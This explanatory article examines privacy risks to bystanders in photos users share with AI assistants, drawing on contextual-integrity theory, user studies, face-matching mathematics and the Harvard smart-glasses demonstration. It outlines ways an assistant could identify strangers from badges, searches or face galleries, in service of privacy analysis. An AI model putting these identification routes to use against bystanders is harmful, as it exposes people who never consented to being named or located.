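# Protecting bystanders who appear in photos users share with AI assistants

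## Who is a bystander in a photo shared with an AI assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude accept photographs as well as written questions. A user can photograph a menu and ask for a translation, or upload a picture of a receipt, a rash or a birthday party. The assistant reads the picture using a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and receives the image.

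Many photos that users share with AI assistants show other people. These bystanders did not choose to send their likeness to a provider, and they usually never learn that the user did. The assistant may be able to describe them, name them, or guess at their health or where they live. An assistant that refused to discuss people at all would protect bystanders, but it would be less useful to blind people, who use these systems to learn who and what is around them.

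A bystander is anyone other than the user who appears in an image the user shares with an assistant. An incidental bystander is one the photographer did not mean to capture, such as a passer-by.

Researchers who study cameras often define "bystander" more narrowly. *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (Hasan, Crandall and colleagues) calls anyone who matters to the meaning of the photo, for instance because the photographer aimed at them, a "subject", and counts only the other people in the frame as bystanders. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines bystanders as people whom a camera can capture or recognise but who have no direct control of it or access to it. Corbett et al. (2023), who work on augmented-reality devices, use the term for the people surrounding a device while someone uses it. *BLINDSPOT*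 (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) defines a bystander as a non-user in the camera's view who has not explicitly agreed to the recording.

Hasan and colleagues do not count a friend who poses for a picture as a bystander, and Al Aaraj and Markopoulou stop counting her as one once she consents to being photographed. These definitions make sense when the concern is the moment of capture. With an AI assistant, the decisive act is the later upload, and the uploader may not have taken the photo, which could be a screenshot from a group chat. A friend who agreed to be photographed has not necessarily agreed to have an assistant assess her health.

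The narrow definition is also hard to apply from the picture alone. Hasan and colleagues trained software to separate subjects from bystanders. It was right 93% of the time when all human raters agreed about a person, and 80% when only two thirds agreed. An assistant that protected only incidental bystanders would have to make this judgment on every upload. Even the wide definition requires some guesswork, since a portrait doesn't show whether the face is the user's.

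### The café photo

Suppose a user photographs a friend over lunch in a café and shares the picture with an assistant. The picture also shows a waiter with a name badge and a stranger's child in school uniform. The friend posed, but the waiter and the child are incidental bystanders. The user might ask what the menu says, who the waiter is, where the child goes to school, or whether the friend looks ill.

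The same photo file is used for all four questions, and it contains a lot of information. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) lists the kinds of private information that images can reveal. The list includes faces as biometric data, images of children as a separate category, names as legal identifiers, landmarks that reveal location, occupation, and disability. The café photo includes information from most of these categories, none of which is needed to answer the question about the menu.

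*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit disclosure, where the image itself shows the sensitive fact, from implicit disclosure, where the fact can be inferred from a combination of clues. The name on the badge is disclosed explicitly, while the child's school may have to be inferred from a crest, a blazer colour and a street sign seen through the window.

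### From upload to storage

The user's device normally sends the whole photo, but software on the device could filter it first. Chaudhari and colleagues built a prototype that blurs or masks sensitive objects before upload, and Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built one that blurs faces on the phone. Without such a filter, the provider has a picture of any bystanders in it before anyone asks about them.

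Providers can also check the images they receive. OpenAI, for example, blocks users from submitting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. A provider can therefore block a whole category of image, but blocking every picture with a stranger in it would also block the photo of the café menu. OpenAI also states that its models do not process file names or metadata, the hidden data that can include where a photo was taken. Anthropic's *Vision* guide has a similar statement about Claude. This keeps the model from getting the café's address from metadata, but the sign over the counter could still reveal it.

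Next the system converts the picture into model input. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Each patch counts as one visual token, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The grid covers the entire frame, so it includes the child as well as the menu.

How much detail survives depends on how the photo is resized. Suppose a photo is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and the waiter's badge is 120 pixels across. Under Anthropic's published limits, its standard-resolution models would receive the badge at about 38 pixels, and Claude 4.7 and later models at about 66. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at the default setting for developers, would receive all 120, because the photo needs 125 × 94 = 11,750 patches, well under the limit of 30,000. At OpenAI's "low" setting, which fits the image into 512 by 512 pixels, the badge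 would shrink to 15 pixels, too few for a legible name. Higher resolution helps a user with small print on a menu, but it also makes details in the background clearer.

The model then writes its answer, which can harm a bystander without naming them. Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in images, but that rule doesn't cover other questions about them, and Meta lists questions about people among the intended uses of its Muse Spark model. The answer can also be false. OpenAI warns that its models may describe images incorrectly, and a mistake about whether the friend looks drunk matters more than a mistake about the soup. Claude has access to every image from earlier turns of a conversation, so a user who began by asking about the menu can later ask about the child without uploading anything new.

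Many assistants can also call tools such as web search. To find out who the waiter is, an assistant might search for the first name on the badge and the name of the café. The search passes facts about the waiter to another service and may bring back facts that weren't in the photo. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDP-Bench* that a model that acts through tools may obtain sensitive information as well as reveal it, and that the people concerned get neither notice nor a chance to opt out.

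The provider may keep the image afterwards, for a period that varies by product. Anthropic's service for developers lets them upload a file once and refer to it in many later requests. While a copy is stored, someone could still ask questions about the people in the photo, or a security breach could expose it.

### Contextual integrity

The child's case seems worse than the waiter's, and the menu seems harmless, although the image is the same. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for such differences. She used the term in the 1990s and built a full argument about public surveillance around it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under the theory, information should flow only as the norms of its original setting allow. Privacy therefore does not require secrecy. Patients lose no privacy by telling a doctor about their symptoms, but they would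 lose some if the doctor told their employer.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient). Consent is one of many such conditions, along with confidentiality, a legal duty, and reciprocity. A description that leaves out any of the five parameters is ambiguous.

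Two scenarios in *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, show that an image alone may not be enough to determine whether sharing it is appropriate. In both, a photographer at a festival captures someone in traditional dress, from which a viewer can infer a cultural affiliation. Sharing the picture with an archivist who documents public events is appropriate, but sharing it with an employer who is screening applicants is not appropriate when the person pictured doesn't know about it.

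For the café, the comparison runs between what people in the room learn anyway and what the user would learn from the assistant.

| Parameter | Waiter's name, in the café | Waiter's identity, from the assistant | Child's school, in the café | Child's school, from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The waiter | The waiter | The child | The child |
| Sender | The waiter, by wearing a badge | The assistant | The child, by wearing a uniform | The assistant |
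| Recipient | Customers | The user | People nearby | The user |
| Type of information | First name | Full name, perhaps an online profile | A crest that some locals know | The school's name and address |
| Condition of transfer | Face to face, for the sake of service | Without the waiter's knowledge | In mutual view | Without a parent's knowledge |

With the waiter, much depends on the type of information. He wears the badge so that customers can call him by his first name, and an assistant that reads it out to a customer stays close to that purpose. His surname and online profile serve a different purpose, because they let a customer find him after work.

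Even the modest answer is a problem for the child, because a stranger who knows the school's name knows where the child will be on most weekday afternoons. Nissenbaum compares this kind of inference to a food chain, in which higher-order data feed on lower-order data, and retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party lets slip that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but the two together do. A crest and a street sign can combine in the same way to identify a school, so permission to see each of them is not permission to know the school.

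A flow of information can break with custom and still be acceptable. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of established norms, then weighs the interests of everyone concerned, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. When a blind customer asks an assistant to read the waiter's badge, information flows to a new company, but the customer learns only what sighted customers can already read. That seems a good reason to allow it. The judgment can also depend on what the recipient does with the information, which the five parameters do not cover. Nissenbaum now thinks "use" may have to become a sixth. This matters because a provider could use the café photo to answer one question or for something else entirely.

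### Were they not in public anyway?

One objection to protecting the waiter and the child is that they were in plain view, and anybody in the café could have looked at them. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, takes this objection seriously before answering it. On this view, someone who walks downtown in a red sweater has shown everyone on the street what they are wearing. They cannot ask people to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, because that would restrict others' freedom for the sake of a trivial fact. American judges have reasoned similarly. In *Florida v. Riley*, the Supreme Court found no illegal search when a police officer looked into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet.

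Nissenbaum replies that the objection overstates what people have agreed to. Shoppers accept that other shoppers will see into their trolleys, but that doesn't mean they accept a company recording the contents, selling the record and building a profile from it. People can expose something to view without giving up control over it, just as copyright lets an author publish a book and still decide who may reprint it. In the 2019 article, she adds that a camera removes reciprocity, because the people it films cannot see who is watching them. The child could have noticed a man staring from the next table, but cannot notice a question typed into a phone.

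Nissenbaum was writing about databases and companies that merged records on millions of people, not about a single lunch photo. Her argument gives little reason to object when an assistant translates a menu with a blurred elbow at the edge of the picture. It applies more strongly when the assistant connects the photo with what it learned in training or can find on the web, because the assistant is then merging information on demand. The waiter's situation is almost exactly like one of her smaller examples, in which people take offence when a stranger in a public square asks for their name, even though anyone there can see them. If an assistant supplied the waiter's name, the stranger wouldn't need to ask, and the waiter would lose the chance to refuse.

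Norms change, and people may get used to this. Nissenbaum concedes that custom alone would be a weak defence, so she looks for something of value that the norms protect. She draws on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people shape their relationships by deciding who knows what about them. The friend in the photo may have told her sister about an illness but not yet told the user. If the assistant guesses from her pallor that she is ill, it makes that decision for her, whether the lunch was in a café or at home.

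### Why the user's consent is not enough

The user accepted the provider's terms and chose to upload the picture. That choice exposes three other people who did not agree to the terms or the upload. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what others decide to share. *Interdependent Privacy* (Biczók and Chia, 2013) is an early paper on it. The best-known case is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm used Facebook to gather data from people who had agreed to take a survey, and from their friends, who had not.

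Consent matters because it comes from the person who bears the consequences. A user who gets the answer is badly placed to decide for the waiter who gets the unwanted visitor. Often the user does not realise there is a decision to make. Hussain and colleagues cite a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell in which people protect others only if they first realise that data are flowing, then recognise that someone else has a stake in the data, and then act respectfully. A person who wants a menu translated can fail at the first step because they never thought of the photo as data about a child.

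Software can wrongly infer a bystander's consent from the user's behaviour. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou discuss an earlier system that treated a camera wearer's attention to another person as a sign that the person had agreed. If the wearer looks at a stranger while asking for directions, the system leaves the stranger's face unblurred. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call this an agency gap because the device's owner decides and the bystander has no way to object.

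Asking for consent works for some people in the picture. The user can ask the friend across the table, though her consent to the photo would not cover a guess about her health. The waiter might find it awkward to refuse a customer. A parent or guardian would have to give permission for the child. Hasan and colleagues note that getting consent from everyone in the frame is infeasible in a crowded place.

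Much therefore depends on whether the assistant can notice whose interests are at stake. Hussain and colleagues tested eight openly available models, from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on 97 short written scenarios about group photos, contact lists, shared calendars and similar data. Six of the eight recognised in more than 90% of cases that the data belonged to several people. The models did worse at working out who the others were, with seven scoring below 74%. Five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing the data would be appropriate. The correct answer to that question was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% on it. The scenarios contained no images, and newer models may do better.

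## What do people want done with photos they appear in?

Most research on this question is about social networks, where people in a photo may find out that a friend has posted it. Facebook and similar sites let users tag people in a photo, which links it to their profiles. A tagged person can remove the link, but the photo stays online.

Besmer and Lipford studied photo tagging in *Moving beyond untagging* (2010). They held a focus group, then designed and tested a privacy tool based on the concerns they heard. The tool let a tagged person send the uploader suggestions about the photo's privacy. Uploaders were generally accommodating, and participants tended to think that a photo belonged jointly to the people in it.

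Outside such a trial, people objected less often. *Covering Your Face on Facebook*, which combined interviews with a survey, found that many Facebook users had untagged themselves or asked for a photo to be deleted, but did so infrequently. *Untagging on social media* (Birnholtz, Burke and Steele, 2017) drew on Facebook's behavioural data and a survey of 802 people. It describes untagging as a way for people to distance themselves from content that clashes with how they want to appear, but a bystander in a photo sent to an assistant has no tag to remove.

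### Conflicts over shared photos

*Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,033 American crowdworkers about the last time a shared photo had caused a conflict. Of these, 496 had uploaded the photo, and the other 537 were "co-owners", people unhappy about a photo of themselves that someone else had posted. The two groups described different incidents, so their answers can't be matched photo by photo.

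Ninety percent of uploaders had not sought permission or feedback first, and about a third of all uploaders later regretted it. Among co-owners, 96% said nobody had approached them.

The conflicts arose mostly among people who were close. Family made up 41% of the relationships between the people pictured and friends 40%, while acquaintances and co-workers together made up about 6%. Such and colleagues suggest that people are more careful around cameras when they don't trust the photographer. But these figures don't show that strangers mind less, because a stranger in the background would seldom see the photo.

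Some people felt they had a stake in photos they didn't appear in. One participant's husband objected to a picture of the couple's child that the participant had posted without asking. A car owner was embarrassed by a photo taken through his cracked windscreen.

Of the unhappy co-owners, 53% never complained, most often because they didn't want to upset anyone. Co-owners considered 74% of the conflicts resolved when they complained and 36% when they kept quiet. Uploaders thought 86% of their conflicts had been resolved. Taking the photo down resolved the conflict in all 338 cases where it happened, while doing nothing resolved about a third of 441 cases. Uploaders rarely compromised, cropping someone out in ten cases and blurring a face in one.

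Silence is therefore poor evidence of consent, even between friends. A provider has even less reason to treat silence as consent, because bystanders can't complain about uploads they don't know about.

People do not generally dislike appearing in other people's photos. Almost all the participants in the study by Such and colleagues (99.3%) reported a conflict, but only about one in ten rated theirs at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of severity. In the previous two months, 42% of co-owners (people pictured in photos that someone else shared) had been happy about such a photo at least five times, while only 3% had been unhappy that often. An assistant that treated every visible face as a violation would misjudge what most people want.

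### Cameras that people wear

Camera glasses make it harder to notice a photo being taken. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China: 232 current or potential wearers and 293 people whom the glasses might capture. They used six scenarios, each set in a public, semi-public or sensitive place and involving either strangers or acquaintances. They asked bystanders what information and protection they expected, and wearers what they were willing to provide.

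Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of their data, and more requests for consent beforehand, than wearers would offer. The gap widened in sensitive settings, where 65–90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. These are stated intentions, and saying in a survey that you would confront a stranger is easier than doing it in a changing room. In a second study, 20 people rated twelve protective technologies in paired interviews. A recurring problem was that tools for refusing a recording made bystanders responsible for protecting themselves.

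People also have to notice the camera and understand what it is for. In *An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (2019), researchers had confederates act out live-streaming at an outdoor party and on a roof deck. Few people at the larger party visibly noticed. All ten people observed on the roof deck reacted, but most of those interviewed at both places misunderstood what was happening, guessing that the confederates were recording a video, taking audio notes, making a video call or playing Pokémon Go. Someone photographing a menu for an AI assistant would look much like someone taking an ordinary photo.

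In each of twelve scenarios presented by Zhao and colleagues, 70–90% of blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell whether someone was capturing them on camera. The scenarios varied the device (smartphone, smart glasses or security camera), the place, and whether the camera's user was a stranger. The survey also asked its 90 participants with visual impairments and 96 sighted participants to rate their comfort in each scenario from 1 to 5.

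Overall comfort did not differ significantly between sighted and visually impaired respondents, but sighted respondents were less comfortable around smart glasses. Follow-up interviews with 16 of the visually impaired respondents may explain why: many associated smart glasses with assistive technology, and 12 were more tolerant of a camera when its user had a disability.

That tolerance had limits. One man accepted that a blind person might use a camera at the door of a public toilet to check it was the right one, but thought the camera should be off inside. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sighted bystanders accepted assistive cameras but did not want to share more than a sighted person would see.

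Visually impaired respondents were less comfortable with cameras in private places than in public ones. But their lowest average comfort score (2.09) was for a stranger wearing smart glasses in a public toilet, and their highest (4.41) was for security cameras in a museum. Both places are open to the public, so comfort seems to depend more on what people do in a place than on whether strangers may enter it.

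The evidence is more mixed on whether people's relationship to the photographer matters. In the survey, whether the camera's user was an acquaintance or a stranger made no significant difference to visually impaired respondents. In the interviews, however, 12 of the 16 expressed high trust in acquaintances, and five found it easier to raise a concern with someone they knew. Knowing the photographer gives people someone to complain to but doesn't guarantee that they will like the photo, which fits with the conflicts that Such and colleagues collected.

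Eleven of the 16 interviewees expected little privacy even in some sensitive places. Some of this was resignation. One said he had no control over what anyone did with images of him, and another pointed out that you can't form an opinion about a camera you don't know is there. Seven still wanted people to ask before photographing them, so low expectations of privacy are a weak basis for a permissive rule.

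### What else is in the picture

Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *More than Meets the Eye*, tested how individual objects change people's willingness to share a photo. They generated images of a person in a café or an office, then added objects while keeping the rest of the scene the same. The 92 participants (51 for the café, 41 for the office) rated their comfort with sharing the person's face from 1 to 5. The average rating for a face alone was 3.13.

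| Object added to the face | Change in comfort, café | Change in comfort, office |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −1.78 | −1.10 |
| Poster | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| Another person's face | −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Tattoo | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Landmark | −0.16 | −0.20 |

Medicine had by far the largest effect, and it was significant in both settings. A second face had a significant effect only in the office, and a poster had one only in the café. When medicine appeared with another object, participants' ratings followed the medicine alone in 65% of cases. Akcay and colleagues call this a dominance effect.

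Participants were 0.81 points less comfortable sharing a face in the office than in the café. It is unclear whether the setting or the person caused this difference, because the café images showed a woman, the office images showed a man, and different participants rated each set. The study's results on objects are more reliable because each participant rated the same face with and without the objects.

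The small effect of landmarks on comfort is a concern because an assistant may be able to work out from a landmark, in seconds, where someone was. Participants did sometimes notice that clues can reveal more in combination. Of the 50 people who rated a landmark and a tattoo together, 28% were less comfortable than with either alone. Still, comfort ratings seem to track what looks sensitive, such as a box of pills, better than what software could deduce.

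The sample is also a reason for caution, because Akcay and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and about a quarter had a doctorate. They told participants to imagine being the subject or the photographer, and Such and colleagues found that people in those two roles had quite different views of the same kind of dispute.

### Stated concern and observed behaviour

In the same study, 90% of participants agreed that they were concerned about their privacy online, but only 74% agreed that they check photos for personal information about themselves before posting. Both figures are self-reported, and neither covers other people's privacy.

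In *Everyone's Privacy Matters!*, Niu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cite a 2016 survey in which more than 95% of participants thought that bystanders' privacy needs deserved consideration. To study what people do in practice, they collected 303,801 images that 6,423 Twitter users had posted. After software and human checks had excluded celebrities and pictures without faces, 27,800 images from 3,036 uploaders remained. The software classified each face as belonging to a subject or to someone who took no active part in the photo.

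Uploaders left 99.64% of non-participants' faces and 98.76% of their friends' faces fully visible. The few who edited photos for privacy usually did so to protect friends. In 106 images they hid friends' faces but left non-participants' faces visible, while in three they did the reverse.

Among the non-participants in a sample of 200 images, Niu and colleagues found passers-by who didn't know about the photo, people who seemed reluctant to be in it, and family members with some access to the camera. They also found shop and restaurant staff who, like the café waiter, understood that customers might photograph them and post the photos.

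The Twitter study shows that uploaders rarely edit photos for other people's sake, so a provider cannot count on users to hide bystanders before sending a photo. Uploaders who leave faces unblurred may still care about the people shown. The researchers could not see whether an uploader had asked permission, or which photos the uploader had decided not to post. In the survey by Such and colleagues, 89% of uploaders said they generally hold back problematic photos. The Twitter study also does not show what the people in the pictures wanted.

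### Predicting one person's preferences

If preferences vary so much, software might try to learn each person's. In *A Multimodal AI Approach for Predicting Personal Privacy Preferences in Photo Sharing*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a given person would be comfortable with a given photo being shared publicly. They used answers from 486 people who each rated 16 scenarios. The answers came from a survey of bystanders in online photos that Niu, Meng-Schneider and colleagues reported in *I am not the primary focus* (2025).

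The method first builds a profile of the person. A vision-language model identifies the factors mentioned in the person's own statement about privacy. It also identifies which features went with comfort or discomfort in the person's earlier answers. The system derives rules from up to six of these earlier answers, keeping a rule only if the same combination of features appears with the same answer in more than two examples. It then adds general rules from earlier research. For a new photo, the system predicts discomfort if any matching rule points to it. Otherwise, the model makes its own estimate.

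The best version was right 84% of the time. A version that saw only the photo and its description was right 66% of the time, one that also had the person's privacy statement 67%, and one that used past answers without checked rules 76%. The published precision and recall imply that about 26% of the answers were of the less common kind, so always guessing the more common answer would be right about 74% of the time. The best version improves on that by about 10 percentage points.

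The best version also found only 60% of the less common answers. The paper does not state whether those answers expressed comfort or discomfort. This matters because a system that misses discomfort exposes someone who would have objected, whereas missing comfort may hide a face unnecessarily.

A few answers from one person can fit many explanations of their preferences. Suppose someone is uncomfortable with three photos taken in bars. They might dislike the bar, the drinks, their expression, or being at the centre of the frame. Six examples are rarely enough to tell these apart, and a rule that fits all six may fail on the next photo. People's own statements of their preferences were often too vague to apply and often disagreed with their ratings, so asking them directly doesn't solve the problem. Group averages also didn't reliably predict what individuals wanted.

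An AI assistant also has no past answers from the waiter, and it would have to recognise him to look them up. A register of privacy preferences would therefore require identifying people who might not want to be identified. Without a register, the assistant must rely on the scene. The best version that used no information about the person scored 78%, only slightly above the baseline. General defaults can catch obvious cases, such as visible medicine, but they will often be wrong about individuals.

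### When the recipient is an AI assistant

Researchers have rarely asked people directly how they feel about someone giving their photo to a chatbot. Research on smart glasses is related, but much of it addresses other questions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one work on responsible adoption that had no participants and another that recorded wearers' accounts of the people around them. Wang and colleagues surveyed bystanders about AI-enabled glasses, but their scenarios varied the place and the relationship and did not compare glasses that analyse an image with glasses that only record it.

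Studies of chatbots mostly concern users' own data. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants considered sharing chatbot data problematic whatever its content, recipient or purpose, particularly without informed consent and anonymisation. They would not accept an AI agent having unrestricted access to their data, even for a benefit worth $200. People this protective of what they type may well object when someone else gives a chatbot their picture, but the survey did not include that question.

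People probably want to be asked first when the recipient is an AI too, since this wish appears in studies of social networks, camera glasses and chatbots alike. They are probably also still sensitive about photos that reveal health information or show them in places such as toilets, because those details are sensitive whoever receives them.

Embarrassment may be less of a concern with AI assistants than on social networks. Many conflicts on social networks concern how a person looks to people they know, and drinking was the most common topic participants named. Co-owners were also more likely than uploaders to believe the photo was public (34% vs. 15%). An assistant's answer normally goes to one user, who already has the picture. Someone who would hate to see a drunken photo posted online might not mind a friend asking an assistant to fix its lighting.

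Worries about inference might be stronger with an AI recipient if people understood the risks, but many don't. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which users assumed that ChatGPT works like a search engine, and other research in which many misunderstood what deleting their data or opting out of training would do. Analysis by software can also raise concerns that have little to do with secrecy. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which both blind camera users and sighted bystanders worried that AI would misrepresent the bystanders.

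Trust in the photographer does not extend to the AI provider that receives the photo. A woman may trust her friend with a lunch photo because she knows the friend's judgment and can complain to her. She has no such relationship with the provider and may not know which one her friend uses.

People disagree about whether showing a photo to an AI assistant counts as sharing it. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, one participant kept pictures of her child off social media by showing photos to AI apps and asking whether a child was in them. Another would neither post a picture from a friend's birthday at an expensive restaurant nor give it to an AI tool, because he felt watched and feared losing his disability benefits. An experiment could test which attitude is more common among bystanders by keeping the photo and photographer the same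 and changing only the recipient: a friend, a public page, an assistant asked to describe the scene, or an assistant asked for a name.

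## How can an assistant work out who someone is?

An assistant can name a bystander in four ways. It can compare the face with a gallery, a stored set of known faces. It can recognise a face that appeared often in its training data. It can read clues elsewhere in the picture, such as a badge, a caption, a uniform or a tattoo. Or it can pass those clues to a search tool and use the results.

Comparing a photo with a gallery can identify anyone in the gallery. The gallery might contain the user's contacts, a company's customers, or everyone whose photo a search engine has found on the open web. The waiter from the café photo could be in that last group without knowing it. Software can also mistake someone outside the gallery for someone in it.

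The people an assistant can recognize from its training alone are mostly famous. A vision-language model learns from a huge number of images with accompanying text. If thousands of them pair the same face with the same name, the model can learn the link, much as it learns what the Eiffel Tower looks like. An actor probably appears in enough captioned images for this to happen, but a waiter in the background of a user's photo almost certainly doesn't.

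An assistant can use clues other than the face to identify people who aren't famous. If a photo shows a waiter, the sign over the counter narrows the possibilities from a city's population to perhaps a dozen staff, and the first name on his badge may narrow them to one. Sometimes the full name is in the picture, on a conference badge or in the caption of a news screenshot. A school crest alone is less specific, because it still leaves a few hundred possible children. People whose jobs require a badge or uniform are the most exposed to this kind of identification.

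With a search tool, an assistant can also identify someone the model hasn't come across before, such as a waiter, if the clues about them match something online, like a staff page or a local news story.

A rule that only forbids an assistant to identify people by their faces doesn't cover other clues or searches. The assistant could still read the waiter's badge, look up the café and find his surname, even if the user had blurred his face. A rule against naming any visible person would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from reading aloud a caption that names someone or telling a blind customer what the badge says.

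### How face matching works

To match faces, software first finds each face in the image, crops it, and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts the crop into a face template, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the face. Engineers train the network on many photos of each person, adjusting it until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to features a person would name, such as the width of the nose.

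The software next calculates how similar two templates are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two templates, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if each template had only two numbers, the similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the software would treat the faces as similar. The similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would be −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

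Finally, the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that its developers have chosen. Two rates describe how well this works. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass the threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the gallery. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so developers have to accept more missed matches to get fewer false ones.

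A single false match rate can also hide differences between groups, because the same match threshold may produce more false matches in one group than in another. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) therefore tests face comparison by gender and ethnicity.

### Why the size of the gallery matters

A phone that unlocks by face compares the person holding it with one or a few owners. A face search compares one face with every face in a database, and each comparison adds another chance of error.

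Suppose the false match rate is one in a million, the hit rate is 95%, and there is a 50% chance that the person in the photo is in the gallery. On average, a search returns 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true matches, whatever the gallery's size, and one false match for every million faces in the gallery.

| Faces in the gallery | False matches per search | True matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
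|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.475 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.475 | 97.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.475 | 32.2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |

The same software that is nearly always right when it searches a list of 500 contacts is nearly always wrong when it searches a gallery of 10 million. Showing only the highest-scoring match would help, because the right person usually scores higher than a lookalike. But with the larger gallery, it would still name somebody in almost every search, including the 52.5% in which it misses the right person or that person isn't in the gallery, so at best fewer than half of the names would be right.

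The 50% chance that a face belongs to one of the user's contacts is reasonable at a family party but far too high for strangers on a street. If only one passer-by in a thousand is among a user's 500 contacts, the expected number of true matches falls to 0.00095 per face, against 0.0005 false ones. Matches would be rare, but about a third of them would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. Siblings resemble each other and photos are often dark or blurred, so errors may be more common in real galleries.

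The waiter is not much safer when few of the matches are correct. A user who sees eleven candidates can discard those who live in another country or are thirty years too old. The search also gives the user the names of ten uninvolved people, and one of them may get the unwanted visitor instead.

Matching faces against a small gallery is accurate, but it can still cause harm. For example, someone hiding from a former partner is likely to be in that partner's contacts, and perhaps in hundreds of the partner's photos.

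### How well vision-language models recognise faces

Most vision-language models were not designed to match faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested a range of them on six standard collections of face photos. These collections are usually used to test whether a system can tell if two photos show the same person, sometimes taken years apart or from different angles. The models picked up useful information about faces but performed worse than specialised software when the task demanded high precision.

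*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, covering 14 tasks in areas including face recognition and authentication. Even advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had considerable room for improvement. Both are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

High precision matters because the number of false matches grows with the number of faces searched. A model that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false matches per search in a gallery of 10 million. With 500 contacts, it would produce an average of one for every two searches. It would also have to process the photos again for each comparison, whereas specialised software computes a template of each face once and then compares templates with simple arithmetic.

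A vision-language model is more useful for comparing a few photos. A manager who has a photo of an employee might ask the model whether the same person appears in a photo of a protest. One comparison would be enough to identify the employee, even one who isn't famous.

Without a second photo to compare, a model can correctly name a face only if it learned the name and face together, so it should be much better at naming famous people than private ones. A head of state may appear in many thousands of captioned pictures, while a waiter may appear in one or none. Many people fall somewhere in between, such as a local councillor, a popular streamer, or a person whose embarrassing photo went viral. A model may also give the waiter the name of an actor who looks similar.

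The benchmark by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel doesn't measure that gap. Its six collections consist mainly of photos of public figures, because researchers could gather many labelled pictures of them. A model may match two photos of an actor more easily if it already recognises the actor, so the scores could overstate how well it would match photos of private people.

Refusals make recognition even harder to measure. Asking Claude for a name, for example, tests whether it follows Anthropic's rule against naming people and reveals little about whether it could recognise the face. A model that refuses may still have that ability, and someone who got round the rule might be able to use it.

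### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024 two Harvard students showed that people could identify strangers with existing products. They used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a built-in camera, with PimEyes, a search engine that uses a photo of a face to find other photos of that face online. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* reports that they identified strangers on the Boston subway and posted a video that went viral.

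The glasses took the picture and PimEyes matched it against a gallery made from the open web, so Meta did not have to offer face recognition. Similarly, a user whose AI assistant has a strict rule against naming people can take the photo to another service. The rule still has some value, since most people won't go to that trouble, and they wouldn't need to if the assistant named strangers on request.

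The demonstration's video of successful identifications doesn't establish how often the method works. The calculation for large galleries suggests that many searches would return the wrong person.

Meta responded that a small white light on the frame signals recording. A passenger who sees the light might realize that a camera is on, but not that someone is looking up their name. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) also mentions a report that people were physically disabling the light to film covertly. According to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*, Meta says the glasses notify a wearer who covers the light.

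### NameTag

Meta was also working on its own face recognition. Its social network, Facebook, had started to recognise people in users' photos in 2010. It shut the system down in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates (Gizmodo, 2026). At the error rate assumed above, a search through a billion templates would wrongly match about a thousand people. Meta also considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses, but left it out because of technical problems and ethical concerns.

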